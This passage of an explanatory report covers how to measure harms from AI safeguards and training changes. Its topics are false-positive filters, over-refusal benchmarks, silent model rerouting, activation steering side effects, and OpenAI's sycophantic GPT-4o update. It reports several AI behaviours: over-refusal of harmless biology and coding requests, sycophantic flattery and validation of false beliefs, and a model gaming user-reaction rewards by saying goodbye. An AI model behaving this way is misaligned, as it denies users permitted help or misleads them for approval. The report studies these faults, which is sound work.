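The second method, stratified sampling, makes the effect on microbiologists obvious without collecting any more data. To get the rate for the whole service, the analyst multiplies each field's rate by that field's share of the traffic and adds up the results. This overall figure will be less precise than one from a random sample of the same size, because small fields take up much of the sample.

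The company first has to know who works in which field. It can ask its business customers, or have a language model sort requests by topic, as Sharma and colleagues did to find harmless chemistry questions in a public collection of chats. But the sorting model may make the same mistakes as the filter. If it labels a routine question about growing bacteria as "weapons", the company will leave that question out of the harmless group and miss the false positive.

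Differences as large as the invented one do occur. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless:

| Model | Refused on toxins | Refused on harmless sequences (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% (4.2% to 9.4%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% (32.7% to 42.6%) |

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 refused toxins at similar rates, but Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences. The refusals may come from the models themselves rather than from a separate filter, but in either case a biologist doesn't get an answer.

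Two filters with the same average refusal rate can also affect specialists differently. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and two ordinary classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the same collection of chats, and found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. They don't report how large the difference was.

### Reading flagged requests and replaying old ones

Because flags are rare, reading flagged requests takes far less work than searching random traffic for mistakes. Suppose a filter flags 0.05% of queries, and specialists judge 300 of 400 flagged queries harmless. The share of mistakes is then 75%, give or take 4 points, so the filter wrongly blocks between 0.035% and 0.040% of all queries. A random sample would need about 800,000 queries to include 400 flagged ones. The reviewers should include people who know the field, since a layperson may find an ordinary laboratory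 protocol alarming.

A company can also replay stored traffic through a new filter before releasing the filter. Both the old and new filters process the same requests, as in a paired test, and reviewers need to read only the requests on which the filters disagree. Anthropic could do this with traffic from Fable 5 and its other most capable models, which it keeps for 30 days, partly to reduce false positives.

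Replay has two main weaknesses. If the old filter blocked a request, there is no answer for an output classifier to check, so the company must generate one. The old filter also changed what users asked. Biologists who kept meeting refusals will have reworded their questions or gone elsewhere, so last month's requests contain too few of the harmless questions that the filter refused, which are the ones that matter most. A company can partly correct for this by replaying requests from before the filter existed, or by asking specialists to supply typical questions.

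### Why test sets can mislead

Researchers have published sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous to measure over-refusal. Two well-known sets are XSTest, which has 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 prompts generated by language models. These sets are useful for comparing models, but a model's refusal rate on them can be far from its rate on real traffic.

Every prompt in these sets is a hard case, whereas real traffic consists mostly of easy ones. A model that refuses 10% of a test set may therefore refuse far fewer requests in practice. For specialists, the test sets can instead understate the refusal rate. A filter for chemical weapons should allow XSTest's questions about how to kill a computer process, but it may still block a chemist who asks about purifying a solvent.

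Sharma and colleagues found that the false positives their filter added were more noticeable among chemistry questions than in general traffic. A test set with few chemistry questions would therefore understate the loss to chemists.

Developers also tune their filters on public test sets. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that raised the refusal rate on OR-Bench by no more than 5 percentage points, so a later score on OR-Bench would not be an independent check. They used separate limits for single requests and for longer conversations, which most test sets leave out.

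Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a refusal, and many search for phrases such as "I cannot". *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared one such search with an independent judge on 160 answers, half of them refusals. The search found 46 of the 80 refusals and wrongly flagged one of the 80 other answers. It missed answers that declined politely without a stock phrase. Some of the answers came from models that the researchers had altered so heavily that the models wrote gibberish, so the search may do better on normal text.

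At those error rates, the search would measure a true refusal rate of 20% as about 12.5%. It would measure a true rate of 1% as about 1.8%, because false alarms among the many normal answers would outnumber the missed refusals. The same search can therefore understate over-refusal on a test set and overstate it on real traffic. It would also miss most rerouted requests, since the user still receives an answer.

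### Filters that companies loosened in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately broad filters that sent flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), acknowledged that the filters would catch some harmless requests and reported that they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The filters affected biologists most. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

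The post does not state how many requests fell back before the change, how many of those were harmless, or how the improvement varied between groups of users. An 85% drop could leave professionals no better off. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks came from everyday questions about health and schoolwork, and 100 came from research. If the new classifier let through 850 of the everyday questions and none of the research requests, fallbacks would fall to 150, an 85% drop.

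Anthropic's description suggests a split of this kind. The company expects far fewer fallbacks for people who want to understand symptoms or lab results, and more help for doctors and nurses. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable" for professional biology research. It offers verified life scientists other Claude models with looser filters.

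False positive rates depend on what a company counts as a mistake. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the range it means to block. A vaccine researcher's harmless question about growing a virus falls inside that range, so blocking it counts as correct. An evaluator who wants to measure what users lose has to count such cases separately.

OpenAI had similar trouble with the hacking filter in Codex, its programming tool. In July 2026, false positives led to an emergency rollback within four days, according to Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex. The false positives clustered in particular areas of software development.

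### Answers from a weaker model

The clearest case of undisclosed rerouting also comes from Codex. On 12 February 2026, a paying user of the new GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that the older GPT-5.2 was answering; the log is posted in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

The log does not show why the model was switched, but OpenAI confirmed that it rerouted requests it suspected of being cyberattacks. A notice that a user copied into *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum, reads "We plan to add notifications in all of our Codex surfaces". So the program did not yet notify users when it switched models, though anyone who inspected the logs could find out.

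Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that the program displayed a notice by late April, and that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests, not just the suspicious ones. A few false positives could then give a developer the weaker model for every task, so the share of requests flagged would understate the loss of quality. OpenAI now tells some users that a request needs additional checks and lets them retry with a faster model that may be less capable.

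In September 2025, ChatGPT had similarly switched models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The replacement model was meant to take more care and was not necessarily weaker. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users still objected to being unable to turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened.

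For Fable 5, Anthropic planned to make answers to requests about developing advanced AI models less useful without notifying the user. It disclosed this policy in the 319-page system card published with the model. In the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic lists methods such as activation steering and changes to the prompt. It estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

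The loss could be large for the organisations concerned, even though that average is small. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, 30% of their requests would be affected. If they each sent 30 times as much traffic as the average customer, 1% of their requests would be affected.

AI researchers protested within hours, and a day after the launch Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Under the original policy, users could not have reported the false positives, because they could not have told a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. Counting refusals would not have detected them either, since Fable 5 still answered.

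## Steering a model's internal activations

Anthropic listed activation steering among the methods in its withdrawn plan to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without notice. Researchers have tested steering, which changes a model's internal numbers, mostly on open models. They often find that it alters behaviours they did not mean to change while exam scores stay level. Its adjustable strength helps with measurement, because a developer can increase it until the harm is plain and then use the results to estimate the harm at the strength in use.

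### How steering works

At each of its layers, a model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Such a list can be treated as a point in space, and a trait such as flattery often corresponds to a direction in that space. A common way to find the direction is to compare averages:

1. The model answers a set of questions twice, once with instructions to show the trait and once with instructions to avoid it.
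2. The researcher averages the activations at one layer over each set of answers.
3. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers an automated version that needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The vectors it produces are called persona vectors.

While the model writes, the software changes the activations at the chosen layer:

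h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for one token, v is the steering vector, α is the strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers scale v in different ways, so values of α are not comparable across studies.

### Why other traits move too

A steering vector contains every average difference between the two sets of answers, including unintended ones. If the flattering answers also tend to be longer, adding the vector will probably make the model's answers longer. The later layers then mix the change with everything else they compute.

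Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, mapped these links for 67 behaviours in three open models. They steered each behaviour that responded to steering, using five strengths, and another model scored the answers on all 67, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths tested. Their method could not reliably detect changes below about 0.1 points, so the true number of side effects is probably higher. In a small control experiment, steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from what the vectors encode rather than from disturbing the activations.

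About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. The rest is harder to predict. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity in direction between a new vector and the one for refusal did not predict the new vector's effect on refusals, although some developers check this similarity and treat a low value as reassuring. Overall, similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the side effects.

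### Safe ranges and their limits

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure the harm from steering. The company steered Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20 using 29 "features", directions in the model's activations that an algorithm had found and labelled. Between −5 and 5, no feature clearly lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Outside that range, scores fell steeply.

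Steering did change behaviour inside the "sweet spot". Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised a measure of age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration itself shifted them by only 3.9%. Anthropic estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question and said the noise limited its ability to detect subtle effects. There may therefore be small losses of accuracy inside the sweet spot that it did not detect.

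A range of steering strengths that is safe for one vector or model may not be safe for another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that steers only the tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary. On Llama-3.3-70B, steering for compassion largely preserved capability, but steering for honesty at its working strength lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points. Neutral text fell on the "dishonest" side of the boundary, so the method steered text that needed no correction. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering the small model Phi-3 Mini towards refusal made it refuse more safe requests and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The steered model never refused a benchmark question, so the lower scores reflect a real loss of capability.

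*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. One of the most effective methods raised the presence of the intended concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but caused an average loss of 0.12 across eleven other measures, each rescaled to its own range. No steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also having worse side effects.

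### Steering during training

A developer can also use a persona vector during training, a method called preventative steering. Suppose a company must train a model on data that would teach it to flatter. The company adds the flattery vector during training and removes it before release. Because the vector already produces the flattery, training doesn't need to build the trait into the model's weights.

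*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) continued earlier work on persona vectors from Anthropic's fellows programme. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU scores, but did not check whether it changed refusals. To check this, Tang and colleagues trained each of three open models on data that encouraged either flattery or hallucination (making things up), at steering strengths from 0 to 3, and then sent it harmful requests. The table shows the results for hallucination.

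| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | At strength 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering changed refusals far more than it reduced hallucination, while MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points as the strength varied. Refusals improved, perhaps because the hallucination data had weakened them and steering prevented some of that damage. But an evaluator who looked only at MMLU would have missed a shift of up to 85 points in refusals, and would have missed a decline just as easily.

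The effects were smaller with the flattery data, and the tests gave conflicting results. On Llama, the rate of successful attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while the rate of unsafe answers on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, so that fall is about four answers, and Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

They also steered models during use, which pushed both traits below 6%. Answers stayed coherent except on Llama, where steering against hallucination cut the coherence score to 40%. These results don't show which approach is better, because the models steered during use were the original ones, which showed little of either trait to begin with, whereas preventative steering had to work against training that deliberately instilled the trait. They also measured MMLU only for preventative steering.

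### Putting a floor under one direction

In *The Assistant Axis*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) steer a model's activations only when it strays from its normal role as an assistant. They defined an "Assistant Axis" as the difference between a model's activations in that role and its activations while playing characters such as a ghost or a bard. Models drifted away from the assistant end of the axis in long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature, and were then more likely to give harmful answers.

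Their remedy, activation capping, sets a floor τ on how far the activations point in the assistant direction:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h extends along it. If the floor is 10 and a token's value is 7, the minimum is −3 and the formula adds 3v, which raises the value to 10. If the value is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

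Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tried to elicit them by giving the model a persona. They report no loss of capability on four benchmarks.

Those benchmarks could have missed a loss of a point or more. If capping changed 5% of the answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, a paired test would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 1.5 points on the 1,400 knowledge questions, 1.8 points on the 1,000 mathematics problems, and 2.4 points on the 541 instruction-following tasks. Lu and colleagues also tried many combinations of layers and floors and chose the best one by its scores on the same benchmarks, which favours a combination that scored well by chance. Three of the four benchmarks consist of bounded tasks, which keep a model near the assistant end,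 where capping has the least effect. Requests to write in a particular author's voice cause drift, but none of the benchmarks tests whether capping makes such writing worse.

### Working back from a high dose

Steering allows the same approach that toxicologists use to estimate the effect of a small dose. They often give animals large doses because a small dose would harm too few of them to notice. They then fit a dose-response curve, which relates dose size to effect size, and use it to estimate the effect of a small dose.

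Suppose a company steers its model at strength 1. At strength 10, the model's accuracy on a benchmark falls by 10 points, a loss large enough to detect with a few hundred questions. The loss at strength 1 would be 1 point if loss is proportional to strength, or 0.1 points if it is proportional to the square of strength.

| Strength | Loss on a linear curve (points) | Loss on a quadratic curve (points) |
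|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The two predictions differ by a factor of ten. If the benchmark were typical of real use, a model giving a billion responses a day would produce 10 million extra failures a day under one prediction and 1 million under the other. In general, the factor is the tested strength divided by the strength in use, so the predictions differ more the further one extrapolates.

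There is evidence for both shapes. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove for a simplified model that a small amount of steering raises the average prediction loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by about

½ · V · α²

V measures how much the plausible next tokens differ in their association with the steered trait. There is no term proportional to α because training has already brought the loss to a minimum, where its slope is zero. In experiments on eleven language models, the loss was also U-shaped around α = 0.

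Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found that straight lines described most of their behaviour scores well, with curvature that was "real but small". The two results are compatible. Training minimises prediction loss but not terseness or the refusal rate, so steering can raise or lower these in proportion to α. Benchmark accuracy may combine linear and quadratic effects. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and that the gains vanished or became losses when they reversed the vector. A purely quadratic curve could not produce that result.

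Steering in both directions can separate the linear and quadratic parts of the loss. If the loss at strength α is bα + cα², reversing the vector changes the sign of only the first term. Suppose the loss is 10 points at strength 10 and 6 points at −10. The linear part at strength 10 is half the difference, or 2 points, and the quadratic part is the average, or 8 points. At strength 1 these shrink to 0.2 and 0.08 points, for a total loss of 0.28 points.

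Estimating the effect at strength 1 from tests at 10 and −10 can take far fewer questions than measuring it directly. With 5,000 questions and a flip rate of 20% at both extremes, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.045 points, if the errors of the two runs are independent. A direct test at strength 1, with a flip rate of 3%, would need about 150,000 questions to reach the same standard error. Testing at 5 and 10 instead would give a standard error of about 0.17 points, not much better than the 0.24 points from a direct test with 5,000 questions.

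The saving depends on the formula being right. If the curve had a cubic part that contributed 1 point at strength 10, the calculation would count it as linear and overstate the loss at strength 1 by about 0.1 points, which is as large as the loss on the quadratic curve. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, fitted separate curves to positive and negative strengths because models often respond differently to the two. Intermediate strengths are therefore worth testing as well.

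### When the curve misleads

Xu and colleagues found that the usefulness of the output stays near its peak in a narrow range of steering strengths around zero, then declines and eventually levels off. If the strength in use falls within that range, a straight line from zero to the loss measured at a high strength overstates the loss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that under very strong steering the output no longer depends on the prompt, so stronger steering can hardly make it worse. Once the loss has levelled off, measuring it at a higher strength therefore gives a shallower line and a smaller predicted loss. If the loss were 40 points at both strength 20 and strength 40, a line to the first would predict a loss of 2 points at strength 1, and a line to the second would predict only 1.

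Methods with a threshold, such as activation capping, have no single dose. Raising the floor moves each affected token further and also affects more tokens, so the harm can increase sharply when the floor reaches the range of ordinary text. The calculation also assumes no loss at strength zero, but the steering software may contain faults that do harm at any strength. Comparing the normal system with one running the software at α = 0 would reveal these faults.

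A curve drawn from one set of prompts may not hold for others. In tests of 13 methods on the smaller Gemma model, Yang and colleagues chose the steering strengths using English prompts, then tried prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For 11 of the 13 methods, steering made answers less relevant than it had in English. With the simple difference-of-averages method, the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 points on a scale from 0 to 2. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that activation caps set in English do not transfer to other languages. A company would need a separate curve for each language, and for rare kinds of request it may not have enough prompts to draw one.

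Single-turn tests can also miss losses that build up over long conversations, because the model rereads its own steered text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B over 20 turns, with steering strengths chosen on the first turn. With ordinary additive steering, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck repeating itself. With a system prompt instead of steering, the share fell from 91% to 71%. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, notes that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely on single-turn chat, while companies increasingly use the same models as agents that run tools over many steps.

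### Steering in products

Little is public about steering in products with many users. Anthropic disclosed its plan for Fable 5 but did not include measurements of how much worse the answers would be. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* describes a demonstration tool from the company Ramp that steers Gemma 3 27B. Ramp tried 1,280 configurations to choose the layers and strengths.

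No company is known to have published a live A/B test of steering. Such a test could randomly assign users to several steering strengths, instead of just on or off, to measure how quality changes with strength on real requests. Strengths high enough to make the harm obvious would give some users obviously bad answers, so a company would have to test those strengths offline.

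## A GPT-4o update that users' ratings approved

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Users had preferred the new version in a live A/B test before the release. Google's Gemini test could have missed a small loss because users rate so few responses. More ratings would not have helped OpenAI's test detect the sycophancy, because it measured how much users liked the answers, and they liked the flattering ones.

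### How the update passed its checks

A short post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The second post lists four kinds of check before a release:

1. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
2. Expert testers talked to the model and judged how it felt to use. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
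3. Safety evaluations looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, and a bad result could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for made-up facts and deception, but mainly to track progress.
4. A live A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, though OpenAI published no figures from either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

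The expert testers were less happy, but the two accounts differ on how clearly they identified the problem. According to OpenAI, some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team behind the vibe check had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because a company can test for a fault once someone has named it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its published guidelines said models should avoid the behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

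OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' unease and released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

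The previous version had the same fault, though less severely. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. Flattery can build up over successive updates if the company tests each version only against the one before, as can the small losses described in the first section.

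### Training and testing on the same signal

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

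If the assessment is right, the A/B test was not an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted them to see whether it had improved. A higher count could mean that the answers were better, or only that the model had learned what earns a thumbs-up.

An experiment at Meta isolates this mechanism. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how heavily training rewarded answers likely to receive a heart emoji. They then compared the versions in a live test with about a million prompts per version.

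| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts received (95% interval) | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% (+0.7% to +19%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% (+19% to +37%) | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to say goodbye. In some conversations it did so at every turn, whatever the user typed. A separate model trained on expert annotators' judgements produced the helpfulness score. The score's units are arbitrary, so a 16% fall does not mean that 16% of answers got worse, but helpfulness clearly fell. An analyst who saw only the hearts would still have chosen the third version with great confidence (p = 0.000000004).

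### What a larger sample cannot do

An invented example shows how approval can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose that in 50 of every 1,000 requests the user has a false belief, such as that a contract can be ended without notice. The old version corrects 40 of these users and agrees with 10, while the new version corrects 30 and agrees with 20. Users give a thumbs-up to 40% of corrections and 80% of agreements. They also give the new version a few more thumbs-up ratings on the other 950 requests because its tone is warmer, although both versions are equally accurate on those requests.

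| Per 1,000 requests | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from the 50 mistaken users | 24 | 28 |
| Thumbs-up from the other 950 | 676 | 692 |
| **All thumbs-up** | **700** | **720** |
| Right answers to the 50 mistaken users | 40 | 30 |
| Right answers to the other 950 | 900 | 900 |
| **All right answers** | **940** | **930** |

Approval rises by two points and accuracy falls by one. With 1,000 ratings per arm, the 95% interval for the change in approval runs from −2 to +6 points, and the test has about a one-in-six chance of finding a significant gain. With 100,000 ratings per arm, the interval runs from 1.6 to 2.4 points, and the test is almost certain to find a significant gain. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate of approval more precise but doesn't measure accuracy, so a bigger test here makes a bad release more likely. A non-inferiority test on thumbs-up ratings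 would not help either, because the new version passes at any margin.

A test aimed at this fault could be very small. The share of mistaken users the model agrees with rises from 20% to 40%. By the rule from the first section, testing each version on about 85 prompts from mistaken users gives an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar split between accuracy and approval. They used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini an accuracy-first persona, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one, and included a baseline with no special instructions. They measured how often each version still had the right answer after repeated challenges. Separately, they had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of the versions.

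| Persona | Accuracy without pressure (MMLU-Pro) | Accuracy after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The difference barely showed on the standard exam. On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first persona 0.64 points lower than the baseline for satisfaction and 0.78 lower for respect. The accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, and the prompts changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so participants may have disliked the persona's bluntness rather than its accuracy. The sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the baseline, but with about 50 people per persona, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 points or more.

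### What each metric records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how a user felt about an answer at that moment, so it misses harm the user does not recognise. Few users choose to rate at all. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. It used a model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example because Claude had confirmed a dubious belief or made a personal decision for the user. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users had acted against their own values or judgement, which they often said they regretted. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, and people who seek validation may be generous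 raters anyway.

User ratings can also penalize safe behavior. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting users' heart reactions sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom react warmly to being refused. A company that relied on those scores could mistake a gain in safety for a loss of quality.

A side-by-side choice shows which of two answers a user prefers, but only some users are shown a pair and bother to compare them, and they may choose based on manner rather than substance. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic system received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more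 likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Retries and edits reveal faults that users notice and care enough to fix. They come from a much wider group of users than thumbs ratings do, because anyone who continues a conversation may supply them. Nam and colleagues estimated developers' satisfaction from the sentiment of their next message, which is available whenever a user replies. Only about 0.2% of turns were extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive. A user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to retry, so users may correct a sycophantic model less often. Edits can also be a good sign. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised their own emails after feedback from one of the personas. They added about 15 words with the accuracy-first persona and 7 with the mildly sycophantic one, probably because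 the first gave them more to fix. The final emails were about equally good.

Session length can be measured for every user, but a session can run long either because the first answers failed or because the user is absorbed. In the policy discussions, all four personas averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 exchanges, with no significant difference, although a limit of seven exchanges may have hidden some of the effect. More use is also not necessarily good for the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

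Return visits too cover every user, and they seem a better guide to lasting value than a rating given within seconds, but people also return out of habit or because they enjoy being told they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more certain of being in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Nobody could check who was right in these conflicts. In a companion experiment, 804 people read conflicts in which outside readers had judged the narrator to be wrong, and willingness to make amends fell by 28%. The published version,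 by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), has three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help when users come to regret an answer, but it will not help when they never notice the flattery. Users had preferred the faulty version, and it had also scored higher on daily return visits.

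### The case for asking users

User metrics cover tasks that no test set contains. People bring a chatbot their own contracts, family quarrels and half-finished programs, in many languages, and only they know what they wanted. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Within three days of the release, users' written complaints also exposed the GPT-4o fault, which the totals in the A/B test had not shown.

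Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much such comments add. They took 1,000 real chats in which users had objected to an answer or rephrased their request, and had models revise the answer with and without seeing the user's reaction. Seeing the reaction raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The test partly favoured models that saw the reaction, because a problem counted as fixed when the model did what the user had asked. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the automatic grading. Feedback still helped in a test with much more reliable grading, in which the researchers planted errors in good answers and simulated the users' reactions. There it raised the share fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small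 one.

An AI judge was a poor substitute for the users. In real chats where only the informed revision had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. But a company needs to sort user feedback before counting it as evidence of quality. Only 48% of the objections applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then asks for a vegan version has corrected the model, but the first recipe was not wrong.

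### How much weight a tester's unease deserves

The testers were right about GPT-4o, but one success does not show that their unease is reliable. OpenAI has not reported how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If, for example, one update in ten is seriously flawed, and testers object to 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones, then out of 100 updates they would object to 8 flawed and 18 sound ones. An objection would be right 31% of the time, which is too low to justify cancelling every update that testers object to, but high enough to justify delaying one for a few days to test for the suspected fault.

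If testers suspect that a new version flatters users, a good A/B result is no evidence that they are mistaken, because a flattering version is at least as likely to win the test as a sound one.

A company can turn a vague impression into a measurement by having reviewers compare unlabelled answers from the old and new versions. If they find the new version more flattering in 120 of 200 pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.006). Reviewers should also read a random sample of whole conversations without a checklist, because the next fault may be one that nobody has identified yet. If a fault occurs in 1% of conversations, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example, though a reviewer still has to recognise it.

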